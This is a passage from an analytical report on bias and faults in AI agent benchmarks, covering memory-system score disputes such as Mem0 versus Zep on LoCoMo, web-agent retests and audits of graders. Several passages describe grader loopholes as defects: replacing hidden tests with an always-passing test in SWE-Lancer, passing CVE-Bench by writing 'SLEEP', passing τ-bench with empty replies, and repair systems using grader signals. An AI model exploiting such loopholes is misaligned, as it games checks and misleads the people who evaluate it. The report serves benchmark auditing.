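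| REUSE, twentieth round after three acceptances, eight versions per round | Impossible | None |

In the last row, even a version that won all 40 tasks would be rejected. Developers can avoid this by choosing one promising version on their development data and testing it on the hidden tasks only when they have good reason to expect an improvement.

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a simpler problem than an agent benchmark. A small language model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. The hidden benchmark had 2,000 examples, and the researchers measured the real improvement on another 50,000 examples that no method could use. In the table, acceptances are totals over 30 repetitions and the other figures are averages.

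| Rule for accepting a version | False acceptances | Real improvement (points) | Overstatement on the benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if better than the current version | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Separate 5% test for each version | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 possible tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Accepting the highest score produced a program just as good as the one REUSE produced. Nearly a fifth of the changes accepted this way were useless or harmful, but the harm was small and other changes outweighed it. In this experiment, the advantage of REUSE was that each change it accepted could be trusted.

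The comparison also favours REUSE because it first screened its versions on 20,000 development examples and sent only promising ones to the hidden benchmark, about four per run in a follow-up experiment. The other methods used the hidden benchmark in every round. When the team made REUSE do the same, it still made no false acceptances, but it accepted an average of 1.0 version per run instead of 3.2, so much of its progress seems to depend on good screening. In another follow-up, the team deliberately weakened the screening and used a hidden benchmark of 10,000 examples. REUSE rejected all nine versions that were no better than the current one, whereas accepting every version that passed the screening led to six false acceptances.

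The lower bound on total improvement was also very conservative, averaging 0.74 points in ten further runs with 2,000 hidden examples, while the real improvement averaged 6.38 points.

These drawbacks would be greater for most agents. Many agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks or fewer, and few developers would willingly give up the records of failed tasks, which help them find bugs, so they would need a second set of tasks for debugging. The guarantee also covers only the kind of work that the hidden tasks represent, as with the Thresholdout algorithm of Dwork and colleagues.

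### Do models do better on the benchmarks that labs report?

If AI companies were heavily optimising their models for particular benchmarks, those models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a statistical model that puts many benchmarks on one scale. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

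score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The test of optimisation compared nine "optimized-for" benchmarks, on which at least one of eight major AI developers had publicly reported a score, with ten others. All were from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. When each model's capability was estimated separately from each group, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks. Leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference is equivalent to two to three months of progress.

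Ho and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the difference by repeatedly dividing the benchmarks into two random groups. They repeated the analysis with different benchmarks fixing the scale, and the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, averaging 0.22. Random groupings often produced a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the result is not statistically significant.

This is some evidence against very large distortions, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. The paper doesn't report the test's power, or its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If the differences between random groups follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted differences in one direction or both. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference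 would have to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress.

Grouping benchmarks by whether a company reports them also weakens the test, because a company may report a benchmark it didn't train for or train for one it doesn't report. If training for one programming benchmark improves programming in general, scores rise in both groups and the difference between them shrinks, which is correct because the improvement is real. The test also averages over many models, so it could miss a large distortion that affects only a few.

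The same data do show that companies' models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified. They did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

The test has little bearing on benchmarks that people build alongside their own agents. Ho and colleagues left out harnesses designed for a single benchmark, such as the many built for SWE-bench Verified, because including them would distort the estimates of general capability. Those systems are the most likely to be fitted to one benchmark, and few of them have scores on enough other benchmarks for this method to work.

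## Re-evaluations by competitors and independent researchers

A developer's claim is more convincing if other people can rerun the system and get a similar result. But a competitor who reruns it also has a stake in the outcome. Companies that sell memory systems for agents have been retesting one another's products since 2025, and some of their scores for the same product differ by more than 20 points.

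### Mem0's test of Zep

In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) compared their company's memory system with several others, including one from a competitor, Zep. They used LoCoMo, a benchmark neither company built, which Adyasha Maharana and five co-authors released in 2024. It has ten conversations, each between two fictional people. Each conversation is about 26,000 tokens long, is spread over many sessions, and has about 200 questions. In one, a speaker mentions in May 2023 that she painted a sunrise last year. The system has to use the date of the message as well as its text to work out that she painted it in 2022.

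Mem0 scored 66.88%, or 68.44% in a version that also stores a graph of how people, places and things are related. Zep scored 65.99%. The paper also breaks these totals down by question type, but three of the types seem to be mislabeled. Eazo's *Benchmark Evaluation*, the documentation of another memory product, gives the number of LoCoMo questions of each type. With these counts, the paper's totals match its breakdown only if the questions labeled "open-domain" are the 841 that Eazo calls single-hop, and two other labels are also switched. They then match to two decimal places for all three systems. The table uses Eazo's names.

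| Type of question | Number | Zep | Mem0 | Mem0 with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop (find one fact) | 841 | 76.60% | 72.93% | 75.71% |
| Temporal (work out dates or order) | 321 | 49.31% | 55.51% | 58.13% |
| Multi-hop (combine several facts) | 282 | 61.70% | 67.13% | 65.71% |
| Open-domain (add general knowledge) | 96 | 41.35% | 51.15% | 47.19% |
| All | 1,540 | 65.99% | 66.88% | 68.44% |

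Zep therefore scored highest of the three on more than half of the questions. It scored lower than the graph version overall, and three quarters of that gap came from the temporal questions.

### Zep's objections

In the 2025 blog post *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep made three complaints about how Mem0 had configured Zep's product. According to Zep, Mem0 had given both speakers the user role in a structure meant for one user and one assistant. It had also added the date to the text of each message instead of using Zep's date field, and had run Zep's searches one after another instead of at the same time.

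Running searches one after another affects speed, not accuracy. With simultaneous searches, Zep measured a 95th-percentile search time of 0.632 seconds, against Mem0's figure of 0.778. The complaint about dates is consistent with Zep's poor results on temporal questions. But dates alone are unlikely to explain all of the nine-point gap between Mem0's score for Zep and Zep's own corrected score of 75.14%. To gain nine points from temporal questions alone, Zep would have had to answer 93% of them correctly.

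Zep published only the combined result of its changes, so we don't know how much each one contributed. Mem0's team reported in its paper that Zep often failed to find memories it had just added, and that the same searches worked considerably better several hours later. Zep's accuracy in such a test may therefore also depend on how long the tester waits before searching.

### The adversarial questions and the arithmetic

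Zep initially claimed 84%. According to Atlan (2026), a data company, Mem0 replied that the correct figure was 58.44% and that Zep had wrongly included LoCoMo's adversarial questions. Zep then acknowledged a calculation error and published the 75.14% figure.

The 446 adversarial questions have no answer in the conversation, and a good system should recognise this. Both companies say they excluded these questions because the dataset has no reference answers for them. Including them could not by itself have produced 84%. A score of 58.44% is 900 correct answers out of 1,540. If Zep had also got all 446 adversarial questions right, it would have scored 1,346 out of 1,986, or 68%. By the same calculation, a score of 75.14% could have risen to at most 81%.

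A more likely mistake is adding the correct adversarial answers to Zep's total while still dividing by 1,540. To reach 84%, Zep would then have needed about 394 correct adversarial answers if its actual score was 58.44%, or about 136 if it was 75.14%, and both counts are possible.

Correcting this mistake leaves the two companies almost 17 points apart. Both final figures exclude the adversarial questions, so the remaining gap must come from the setup, the prompts or the grading. Setup alone could explain it, since Mem0 later listed six configurations from Zep's own website with LoCoMo scores ranging from 62% to 83%.

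Scores also depend on the grading instructions. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page by another competitor, reports scores for one set of answers under two sets of grading instructions. The answers scored 73.8% under Hebb Mind's own instructions and 77.9% under Mem0's, partly because Mem0's accept a list with only one correct item and dates up to 14 days off. The 4.1-point difference is larger than Mem0's original lead over Zep in either version.

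The dispute shows how bias can arise even when a company uses someone else's test. Each company got the ranking it wanted without having to choose the questions. Mem0 gave Zep two scores, both lower than either of the scores Zep gave itself.

### A model that reads the whole conversation

Mem0's paper also tested a language model that had no memory system and received the entire conversation with every question. It scored 72.90%, higher than Zep and both versions of Mem0, but it was much slower. The slowest 5% of its answers took at least 17 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the basic version of Mem0. The basic version also gave the model only about 1,800 tokens per question, instead of 26,000. The paper is therefore good evidence that Mem0 saves time and tokens, but not that it makes answers more accurate than giving the model the entire conversation.

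Zep took this result as a sign that LoCoMo's conversations are too short to test memory. Its corrected score is 2 points above the 72.90% baseline, but Zep copied that baseline from Mem0's paper instead of rerunning it with its own setup.

Other companies have since run their own tests. Memori Labs reported 81.95% for its own product, 79.09% for Zep, 62.47% for Mem0 and 87.52% for a model given the whole conversation. Memori Labs had little stake in whether Zep or Mem0 scored higher, so its results give some support to Zep's side of the dispute, though it may have tested newer versions of Zep and Mem0.

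Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) reports a LoCoMo score of 74.0% for an agent that used the same small model as Mem0 and could search the conversations as ordinary files. Letta also complained that Mem0 had not explained how it ran MemGPT, which Letta's founders created. But Mem0's paper lists MemGPT among the methods with existing LoCoMo results, and seems to have reused published figures.

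Some apparently independent results may also be copies. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) describes a comparison by the company ByteRover as a third-party test. The comparison lists 75.1% for Zep and 66.9% for Mem0. These are the scores that each company published for itself in 2025, rounded to one decimal place, so ByteRover may have reused them.

By 2026 the reported scores were much higher. Mem0 reported 92.5% for a new version of its system, and Zep's *Agent memory built for production* reported 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found that 99 of the 1,540 reference answers were wrong, so a system that answered every question correctly should score only about 93.6%. Zep's 94.7% therefore probably includes credit for some wrong answers. With scores this high, LoCoMo can no longer show which product has the better memory.

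### DolphinBench

In 2026 Mem0 released its own benchmark, *DolphinBench*. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) argue that direct questions make memory tests too easy because they reveal that there is a fact to look up. The benchmark gives the agent tasks instead. In one, a startup's chief executive asks for a small latte without naming a café, and the agent has to remember that she mentioned liking Blue Bottle.

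The benchmark has 600 such tasks for three fictional people: the chief executive, an engineer and a product manager. Each person has about 500,000 tokens of messages covering several years. The team accepted a task only if GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in both runs with the relevant messages and failed in both runs without them.

This check removes tasks that are impossible even with a perfect memory, and most tasks that an agent can do without one. Some guessable tasks will remain, since Luna has a 49% chance (0.7²) of failing twice in a row on a task with a 30% chance of a correct guess.

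The team then compared memory systems in two harnesses, Hermes and Claude Code.

| Memory system | Hermes with GPT-5.6 Luna | Hermes with MiniMax M3 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 70.7% | 47.8% | 32.3% |
| Hindsight | 69.5% | 41.0% | – |
| Honcho | 68.5% | 47.3% | 35.8% |
| Harness's built-in memory | 65.7% | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| Supermemory | 59.2% | 20.0% | – |

Mem0 came first with both models in Hermes, but by only seven tasks out of 600 with Luna and three with MiniMax M3. The paper gives no margin of error, and leads this small could easily be due to chance. Honcho's lead over Mem0 in Claude Code was larger, at 21 tasks. Mem0 beat Hermes's built-in memory by 5 points with Luna and 21 with MiniMax M3, so its advantage depended heavily on the model.

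Based on these results, the benchmark doesn't seem to strongly favour its maker. But the check with and without the relevant messages can't rule out a smaller bias, because it doesn't involve any memory systems. It shows that a task depends on earlier information, but doesn't show whether the mix of tasks is fair.

The way the team wrote the histories may have biased the results. The team planned events along with the facts they would establish or change, recorded which facts each message introduced, and built the tasks from those facts. Mem0's product similarly extracts separate facts from conversations and stores them. A system that keeps the original text might do better on tasks that depend on the exact wording of an old email or the order of events in a long discussion. We can't tell whether this affected the ranking without a second set of tasks from people who don't plan their histories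 this way.

The check also used only Luna. Claude Sonnet 5 completed about a third of the tasks in Claude Code, but nobody knows how many it would have completed if given the relevant messages. If that figure is only 40%, most of its failures have little to do with memory. Running every combination of model and harness with the relevant messages would settle this.

Given what happened on LoCoMo, the most useful missing baseline is a model that receives the whole history. Rathi and colleagues plan longer histories that exceed models' context windows, so the current ones may still fit in some models. Their paper requires every entry to report cost and speed as well as accuracy, so readers could easily see if this baseline was slow or expensive.

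### Eight systems on five kinds of task

Academic researchers have fewer commercial reasons to favour a product, but they often have a system of their own. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested eight memory systems, one of which simply kept the whole history in the prompt. They also tested DCI-Lite, a harness that keeps the original text and lets the model search it with simple commands. The tests covered personal conversations, a large collection of documents, records of agents' actions, specific memory skills, and tasks in simulated environments. Nearly all the tests used the same language model, Qwen3-32B.

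The table gives results for five of the systems on three of the tests. The figures for AMA-Bench, which consists of questions about records of agents' actions, are averages over its three subjects.

| System | LoCoMo (conversations) | HotpotQA (documents) | AMA-Bench (agents' actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 61.5 | 58.0 | 35.4 |
| Mem-T | 66.5 | 63.5 | 22.7 |
| HippoRAG | 58.0 | 83.5 | 20.8 |
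| AMA-Agent | 54.5 | 78.0 | 21.3 |
| DCI-Lite | 45.0 | 87.5 | 31.6 |

Rankings changed with the kind of task. DCI-Lite scored lowest on LoCoMo but beat every memory system on HotpotQA, while Mem-T scored highest on LoCoMo but was 24 points behind DCI-Lite on HotpotQA.

The re-evaluation of AMA-Agent is the most direct check on a system introduced in the same paper as its benchmark. On AMA-Bench, AMA-Agent scored 14 points lower than a model given the whole history. Chen and colleagues examined 60 questions and found that AMA-Agent's memory still contained the answer for 83% of them, so the main problem was retrieving it. AMA-Agent's developers might have configured the search better, and a different language model might have used it better.

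On the simulated tasks, most differences between systems were within the noise. In ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores in a text-based environment, the model succeeded 46.7% of the time without a memory system and at most 43.3% with one. A sheet of rules written by the researchers raised the success rate to 71.7%, so the model could benefit from the right information, but none of the memory systems supplied it. Memory systems also gave no general advantage in MemoryArena.

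Chen and colleagues then built their own system, AutoMEM, which combines DCI-Lite's searches with a stored index. It had the best average rank, but they designed it after seeing how the other systems did on the same benchmarks. It scored 67.3 on LoCoMo, 0.8 more than Mem-T, but that gap is smaller than the study's estimate of random variation on that test (1.4). The study's comparison of existing systems is closer to the neutral comparisons that statisticians recommend, but AutoMEM's rank needs to be confirmed on tests that did not inform its design.

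### HEAMS

*HEAMS*, a November 2026 paper from Mozilla and the AI institute Mila, tests three published memory systems, a prototype of the team's own called MilaMem, and an "in-context" baseline that gives the model as much recent history as fits in a fixed limit. All five use the same agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The suite has ten benchmarks, six published by others and four built by the team. The table shows results on four of the published benchmarks and on the team's own test of whether the agent forgets a fact when a user asks it to.

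| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM (1 million tokens) | STALE (outdated facts) | Deletion requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 93.8% | 51.0% | 29.9% | 69.8% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 81.2% | 71.0% | 44.9% | 48.3% | 0% |
| Letta | 74.2% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 36.4% | 19% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4% | 71.2% | 59.7% | 56.5% | 0% |
| MilaMem | 81.6% | 73.2% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 47% |

The in-context baseline, which gives the model the whole conversation, ranked first on LoCoMo but last on LongMemEval and BEAM, whose histories are much longer. It also did very well on LoCoMo in Mem0's and Memori Labs' tests. A company that tests its memory system only on long histories will therefore report a much larger benefit than one that tests it on short ones.

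The rankings of the dedicated memory systems varied less from test to test. HippoRAG 2 scored higher than Mem0 on all four published tests, although by only one question out of 500 on LongMemEval. Mem0 beat Letta on three of the four. So some rankings hold across tests, at least when one team runs them all with one agent. All four tests consist of questions about past conversations, which may also help explain why the order was more stable than in Chen and colleagues' study.

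MilaMem's best results warrant more caution. It led on LongMemEval by ten questions in a single run, and the team notes that different settings could reorder the leading systems. Its large lead on deletion comes from a test that the team built. Mem0 can delete a stored record by its ID, but the software that connects it to HEAMS doesn't provide that function. Mem0's score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle deletion in an application that used the function. MilaMem is the team's own system, so its operations match the common interface from the start.

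The same problem limits comparisons with published scores. Mem0 claims 94.4% on LongMemEval, against 71.0% in HEAMS, but the test settings differed, so the 23-point gap does not measure how much Mem0 exaggerates. In HEAMS, each system could return only ten memories per search, and the agent used about 1,800 tokens per question with Mem0. Mem0's published result used about 6,800 tokens of retrieved memories per question. HEAMS also used its own prompts and grading instructions, and states that its scores are not directly comparable with public leaderboards.

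Limiting every system to ten memories makes the systems easier to compare, but it may put one that stores short facts at a disadvantage against one that returns whole passages. HippoRAG 2 returned entire conversation sessions, and the agent used about 6,500 tokens per question with it. Equal token limits might produce a different ranking.

### Web agents on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web

Agents that use websites have also scored lower when outside researchers retested them. The WebVoyager benchmark has 643 tasks, such as finding a recipe or looking up a flight, on 15 popular sites. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues retested several agents on their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites. People judged whether the agents had succeeded.

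| Agent | WebVoyager, reported by its developer | Online-Mind2Web, tested by Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 87% | 61% |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30% |

These results are from 2025 or shortly before, and today's agents are far more capable. The relevant findings are the size of the drop and how much it differed between two agents that had looked equally good.

Harder tasks can explain part of the drop, and they can reveal large differences in ability between agents that both score near the maximum on an easy test. But if difficulty were the only cause, it would affect the agents similarly. On an S-shaped curve like the one Ho and colleagues used to compare benchmarks, an increase in difficulty that lowers Operator's score from 87% to 61% would lower Browser Use's from 89% to about 66%, but Browser Use's score fell to 30%.

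Other differences between the tests probably contributed. Xue and colleagues found that a simple agent that relied on a search engine could solve about half of the WebVoyager tasks, so a high score did not require much skill at using websites. They also found that WebVoyager's automatic graders often disagreed with people. Because WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, developers could also have fixed their agents' problems on those sites without making the agents much better at using others.

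As with CORE-Bench, separating these causes would require running the same version of each agent on several sets of tasks, in this case the two benchmarks and some new tasks on WebVoyager's 15 sites. People would have to judge all the attempts.

Online-Mind2Web is not completely neutral either. Some of its authors had built SeeAct, an older web agent that scored about 31% in the same test, and the paper concludes that most newer agents were no better than SeeAct. That conclusion favors the team's own agent, although the paper also reports that Operator, an outside product, did about twice as well as SeeAct.

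## Audits of tasks and scoring

Researchers can also check a benchmark without a second one to compare it with. They can submit answers whose correct score they already know, change details that should not matter, replace the grader, or read the records of successful runs. Any of these checks can reveal a defect, but researchers have to compare the defect's effect on several systems to find out whether it favours one of them.

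| Check | Sign of a general defect | Sign that one system benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an empty answer | It earns credit | One system earns this credit more often by giving up |
| Submit a known correct answer | The grader rejects it | The grader accepts one system's correct work more often than another's |
| Submit every possible answer | It earns credit | One system lists alternatives more often |
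| Change an irrelevant detail | All scores change by a similar amount | One system's score changes much more than the others' |
| Replace the grader | All scores rise or fall together | The ranking changes |
| Inspect successful runs | Some successes are false | One system has more false successes |

### Empty answers and exhaustive lists

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. An agent that does nothing should fail almost every task, but in these tasks the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged.

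For a few other tasks, the grader only checked whether the agent's reply contained a required piece of text, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database. The paper says this inflates airline scores by 40%, but most of that increase comes from the impossible tasks, which such an agent also passes. Printing the database helps on only 2% of the airline tasks (one of 50).

Any agent could exploit these loopholes, but they would favour an agent that gives up more readily than its rivals. The empty-reply test can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't involve the ranked agents.

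Submitting a known correct answer tests for the opposite error, a grader that rejects good work. Builders usually submit their own reference solution, which may take the same approach as their system, so correct work from several different systems is a better test of fairness. These controls can also miss loopholes, as they did in APIFlow-Bench.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The τ-bench results come from a study by Zhu and colleagues, who developed a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. In seven, an agent could pass without the skill being tested or fail despite having it. Seven had graders that could score the result incorrectly, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

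The errors could raise or lower scores. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could replace the hidden tests with a test that always passes and score 100%. In OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. This lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the agent guesses at a database's contents and makes the database pause when a guess is correct. The grader only checked whether the database's log contained the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by including the word anywhere in a query. This fault alone inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Another fault let agents contact a forbidden server directly, when they were supposed to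 make the website do it. The team reports that the repairs together reduced the overestimation by 33 points.

CVE-Bench and the checklist have the same lead author, and several checklist items draw on CVE-Bench. The repairs are good evidence that builders can find serious faults in their own benchmark, but weaker evidence of how much the checklist would help a team that had no part in writing it.

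### A grader that scored the reference solution

A grader can also give the right score one time and the wrong score the next. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) found this problem after running four agents through 4,320 τ-bench sessions.

τ-bench scores a session by recording the state of the database after the agent finishes, resetting the database, running the reference solution on it and comparing the two results. It never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the first score, which is the only one τ-bench's own software uses. But Chen's harness scored each session again after it ended, when the database held the reference solution's result instead of the agent's. The second scoring therefore compared the reference solution with itself, so even an agent that said goodbye without doing anything passed the database check.

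Chen corrected the scores by replaying each agent's recorded actions on a clean database.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |
| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% | −28.8 |

The fault was unrelated to any agent's design, but it still affected the ranking. It counted wrong database changes as passes, which helped the two agents that made more of them. After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third. Its original lead of 0.3 points was well within the margin of error, but its corrected score was clearly below that of Qwen3.7-Plus. The two leading Qwen models were still too close to rank.

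Chen then developed eight checks for graders. Some submit known answers, and others test whether scoring changes the database or whether the order of scoring matters. Chen tested the checks by inserting faults into graders. The checks detected 54 of the 57 faulty versions that behaved measurably differently from the original. All three misses involved a grader that hid its own errors. The checks also failed to detect a separate fault, in which the grader accepts a wrong number if it contains the right one, such as 1250 for 125.

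The checks found 54 of the 57 inserted faults, but Chen designed both the checks and the faults, so this result does not estimate how many unknown faults the checks would find. Chen also could not apply the checks to a second benchmark, because Chen's software could not reconstruct the correct final state of that benchmark's tasks.

### BenchGuard's automated audits

Many faults are visible in a task's files before any agent attempts it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and software setup and asks it to find inconsistencies.

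On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. The instructions for one task specified one data file, but the reference solution used a different one. Another task required chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grader checked for drug names. Human reviewers had missed both defects in several rounds of review.

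A test on BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, shows more clearly what BenchGuard misses. Experts had already revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of these exactly and three more partially. The best single model identified 13 exactly. All five missed the remaining problem, an ambiguous use of the term "frequency ratio".

Precision, the share of reported problems that are real, is harder to establish. On the 17 revised tasks, between 56% and 83% of each model's findings matched an expert correction at least partly. Tu and colleagues point out that this is not true precision, because an unmatched finding may be a real problem that the experts missed. These percentages also leave out the findings on the other 33 tasks.

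The five models reported 383 findings across all 50 tasks, including duplicates, and 272 matched no expert correction. The team reviewed these 272 and judged 24 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency, concentrated in five tasks. Most of the rest were generic complaints about the grader, objections to reasonable scientific choices, or requests for information the agent already had. Precision is about 35% if partial matches and the 24 strong findings count as correct. The audit cost less than $15 and the review took under an hour, so this many false alarms may be acceptable.

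The evidence is not fully independent. BenchGuard found the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all defects it finds. Several BenchGuard authors work at Phylo, the company that published the revised BIXBench tasks, although the paper states that the experts revised the tasks independently of BenchGuard.

BenchGuard can find tasks that accept only one of several valid methods. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution adjusted for patients' sex when comparing gene activity, but the instructions didn't mention this adjustment. An agent that makes it by default would have an advantage. An audit of the files can identify this risk, but measuring the advantage requires running several agents on the original and corrected tasks.

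### Moving the answer away from the centre

Researchers can change a detail of the benchmark that should not matter and see which systems get worse. *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (Xu, Zhong and Yu, 2026) does this with optimisation algorithms, which search for the input that gives a mathematical function its lowest value.

Each algorithm searches a box in which every coordinate runs from −5 to 5. Many classic test functions have their lowest value at the centre, where every coordinate is zero. An algorithm that tends to drift towards zero will score well on them without being good at searching.

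The test runs an algorithm on 13 functions, then moves the lowest point of each by one unit along every coordinate and runs it again. Moving the answer does not change the shape of the function, so a good algorithm should do about as well as before. For each function, the researchers calculate

shift ratio = error after moving the answer / error before moving it

The test flags an algorithm as biased if the geometric mean of its 13 ratios is above 10. For example, an error that grows from 0.0001 to 0.1 gives a ratio of 1,000.

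With five coordinates, the test flagged 6 of 312 published algorithms written by LLMs (1.9%) and 149 of 325 designed by people (45.8%). The results with ten coordinates were similar. Most of the LLM-written algorithms had performed best in a search on benchmarks whose answers were mostly away from the centre, while the human-designed ones came from two software libraries with default settings. The difference therefore doesn't show that LLMs are generally better at avoiding the bias, and Xu and colleagues limit the comparison to these collections.

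They also ran a controlled experiment in which an LLM wrote 200 algorithms per run and an automated search kept those with the best benchmark scores. In 20 runs the answers were at or near the centre, and in another 20 they were moved at random. On problems with ten coordinates, the test flagged the final algorithm in five of the centred runs and none of the others. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.094), and the team had increased the number of runs after seeing early results.

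Biased algorithms reached first place at some point in six centred runs and three shifted runs. They survived to the end in five of the six centred runs and in none of the three shifted runs. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the LLM sometimes proposes biased code whatever the benchmark, and that a centred benchmark helps that code survive.

The researchers then changed the code responsible for the bias and scored the algorithms again, on a scale from 0 to 1.

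| Algorithm | Change to the code | Score with the answer near the centre | Score with the answer moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Replace starting points that a bug had left at zero | 0.80 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.44 |
| Particle swarm | Lower the speed limit from 5, which could carry a point from the edge exactly to the centre, to 4.7 | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.39 → 0.39 |
| CMA-ES | Start at a random point instead of the centre | 0.67 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.23 |

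For the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm, the biased code helped only when the answer was near the centre, so the points it added came from fitting the benchmark. CMA-ES also got much worse at finding moved answers after the change. Starting in the middle is sensible when the answer could be anywhere, so a design choice that suits the benchmark may also be useful elsewhere.

It is harder to know which details should not matter to an LLM agent. Chen translated the tool descriptions in τ-bench's retail tasks from English into Chinese but left the database in English. One agent's success rate rose by 9.6 points, mainly because it stalled less often. The agent may understand the Chinese descriptions better, which would be a real effect of language rather than a defect in the benchmark. But a company that published only the English result would be reporting how well the agent works with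 those particular English descriptions.

### Replacing the grader

A different grader may change agents' scores without changing their ranking. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from another model family scored agents about 11.5 points higher but ranked them identically. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research ability, compared 9,874 verdicts from a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, which agreed on 93%. The Qwen model was more lenient in most disagreements, but changing the grader mainly swapped models that were adjacent in the ranking.

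In other cases, changing the grader changes the winner. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reanalysed AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' attempts at web tasks. Claude ranked first when human experts graded the attempts, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini may be biased towards a model from its own company, but one reversal among four agents is weak evidence of that. Two graders can also share a bias, so an unchanged ranking does not prove that either is unbiased.

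*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found a clearer case of unequal treatment in τ²-bench. In some runs the agent also operates the customer's tools, and the benchmark's regrading software identifies these runs by checking for one particular agent's name. When a closely related agent had made the run, the software left out those tools and replayed the session incorrectly, while a run by the named agent kept its original score.

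The same study examined an announced correction to the grading of banking tasks. The correction only turned failures into passes, but it reversed the relative ranking in 4 of the 136 possible pairs among the leaderboard's 17 submissions and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

### Agents that use the grader's signals

Some agents write several solutions and choose one to submit. If they use signals from the grader to choose, they may come to depend on that grader. *AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 60 systems that repair software.

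Replacing the grader while keeping the tasks and agents the same moved the median system by 3.1 places in the ranking. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ correlation of 0.74, where 1 means identical order. This implies that about 13% of pairs of systems switched order.

The team examined seven systems whose place in the top three had changed. (Two top-three lists can contain at most six systems, so the count presumably covers more than one pair of rankings.) Four of the seven used information from the grader, such as its verdict or written explanation, when choosing a repair. The team blocked this information but left the final grading unchanged. These four systems then moved 3.2 to 4.5 fewer places when the grader changed. For the other three, the reduction was at most 1.1 places.

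This is good evidence that the four systems' ranks depended on access to the grader. The study measured how far systems moved but not whether they moved up or down, so it doesn't show how much their scores were inflated. The dependence matters most to users who can't supply similar feedback, as with the coding agents that relied on HumanEval's example tests.

In six further cases, the team blocked the relevant signal with 18 to 41 lines of code. The paper reports that this reduced the movement between rankings by 55% to 74%, while success rates fell by less than one point. Blocking a randomly chosen signal reduced movement by only 7%, but the team tested this on just one other system.

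AuditRepairBench's method for detecting the dependence did best on cases its own team constructed. Given one case in which blocking a signal worked as intended and one in which it didn't, the method ranked them correctly 96% of the time on the team's cases, 88% on kinds of dependence held back from development, and 83% on cases that two separate groups found without seeing the method. It also needs access to an agent's internal workings, so it doesn't work on most closed commercial products.

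### Reading the runs

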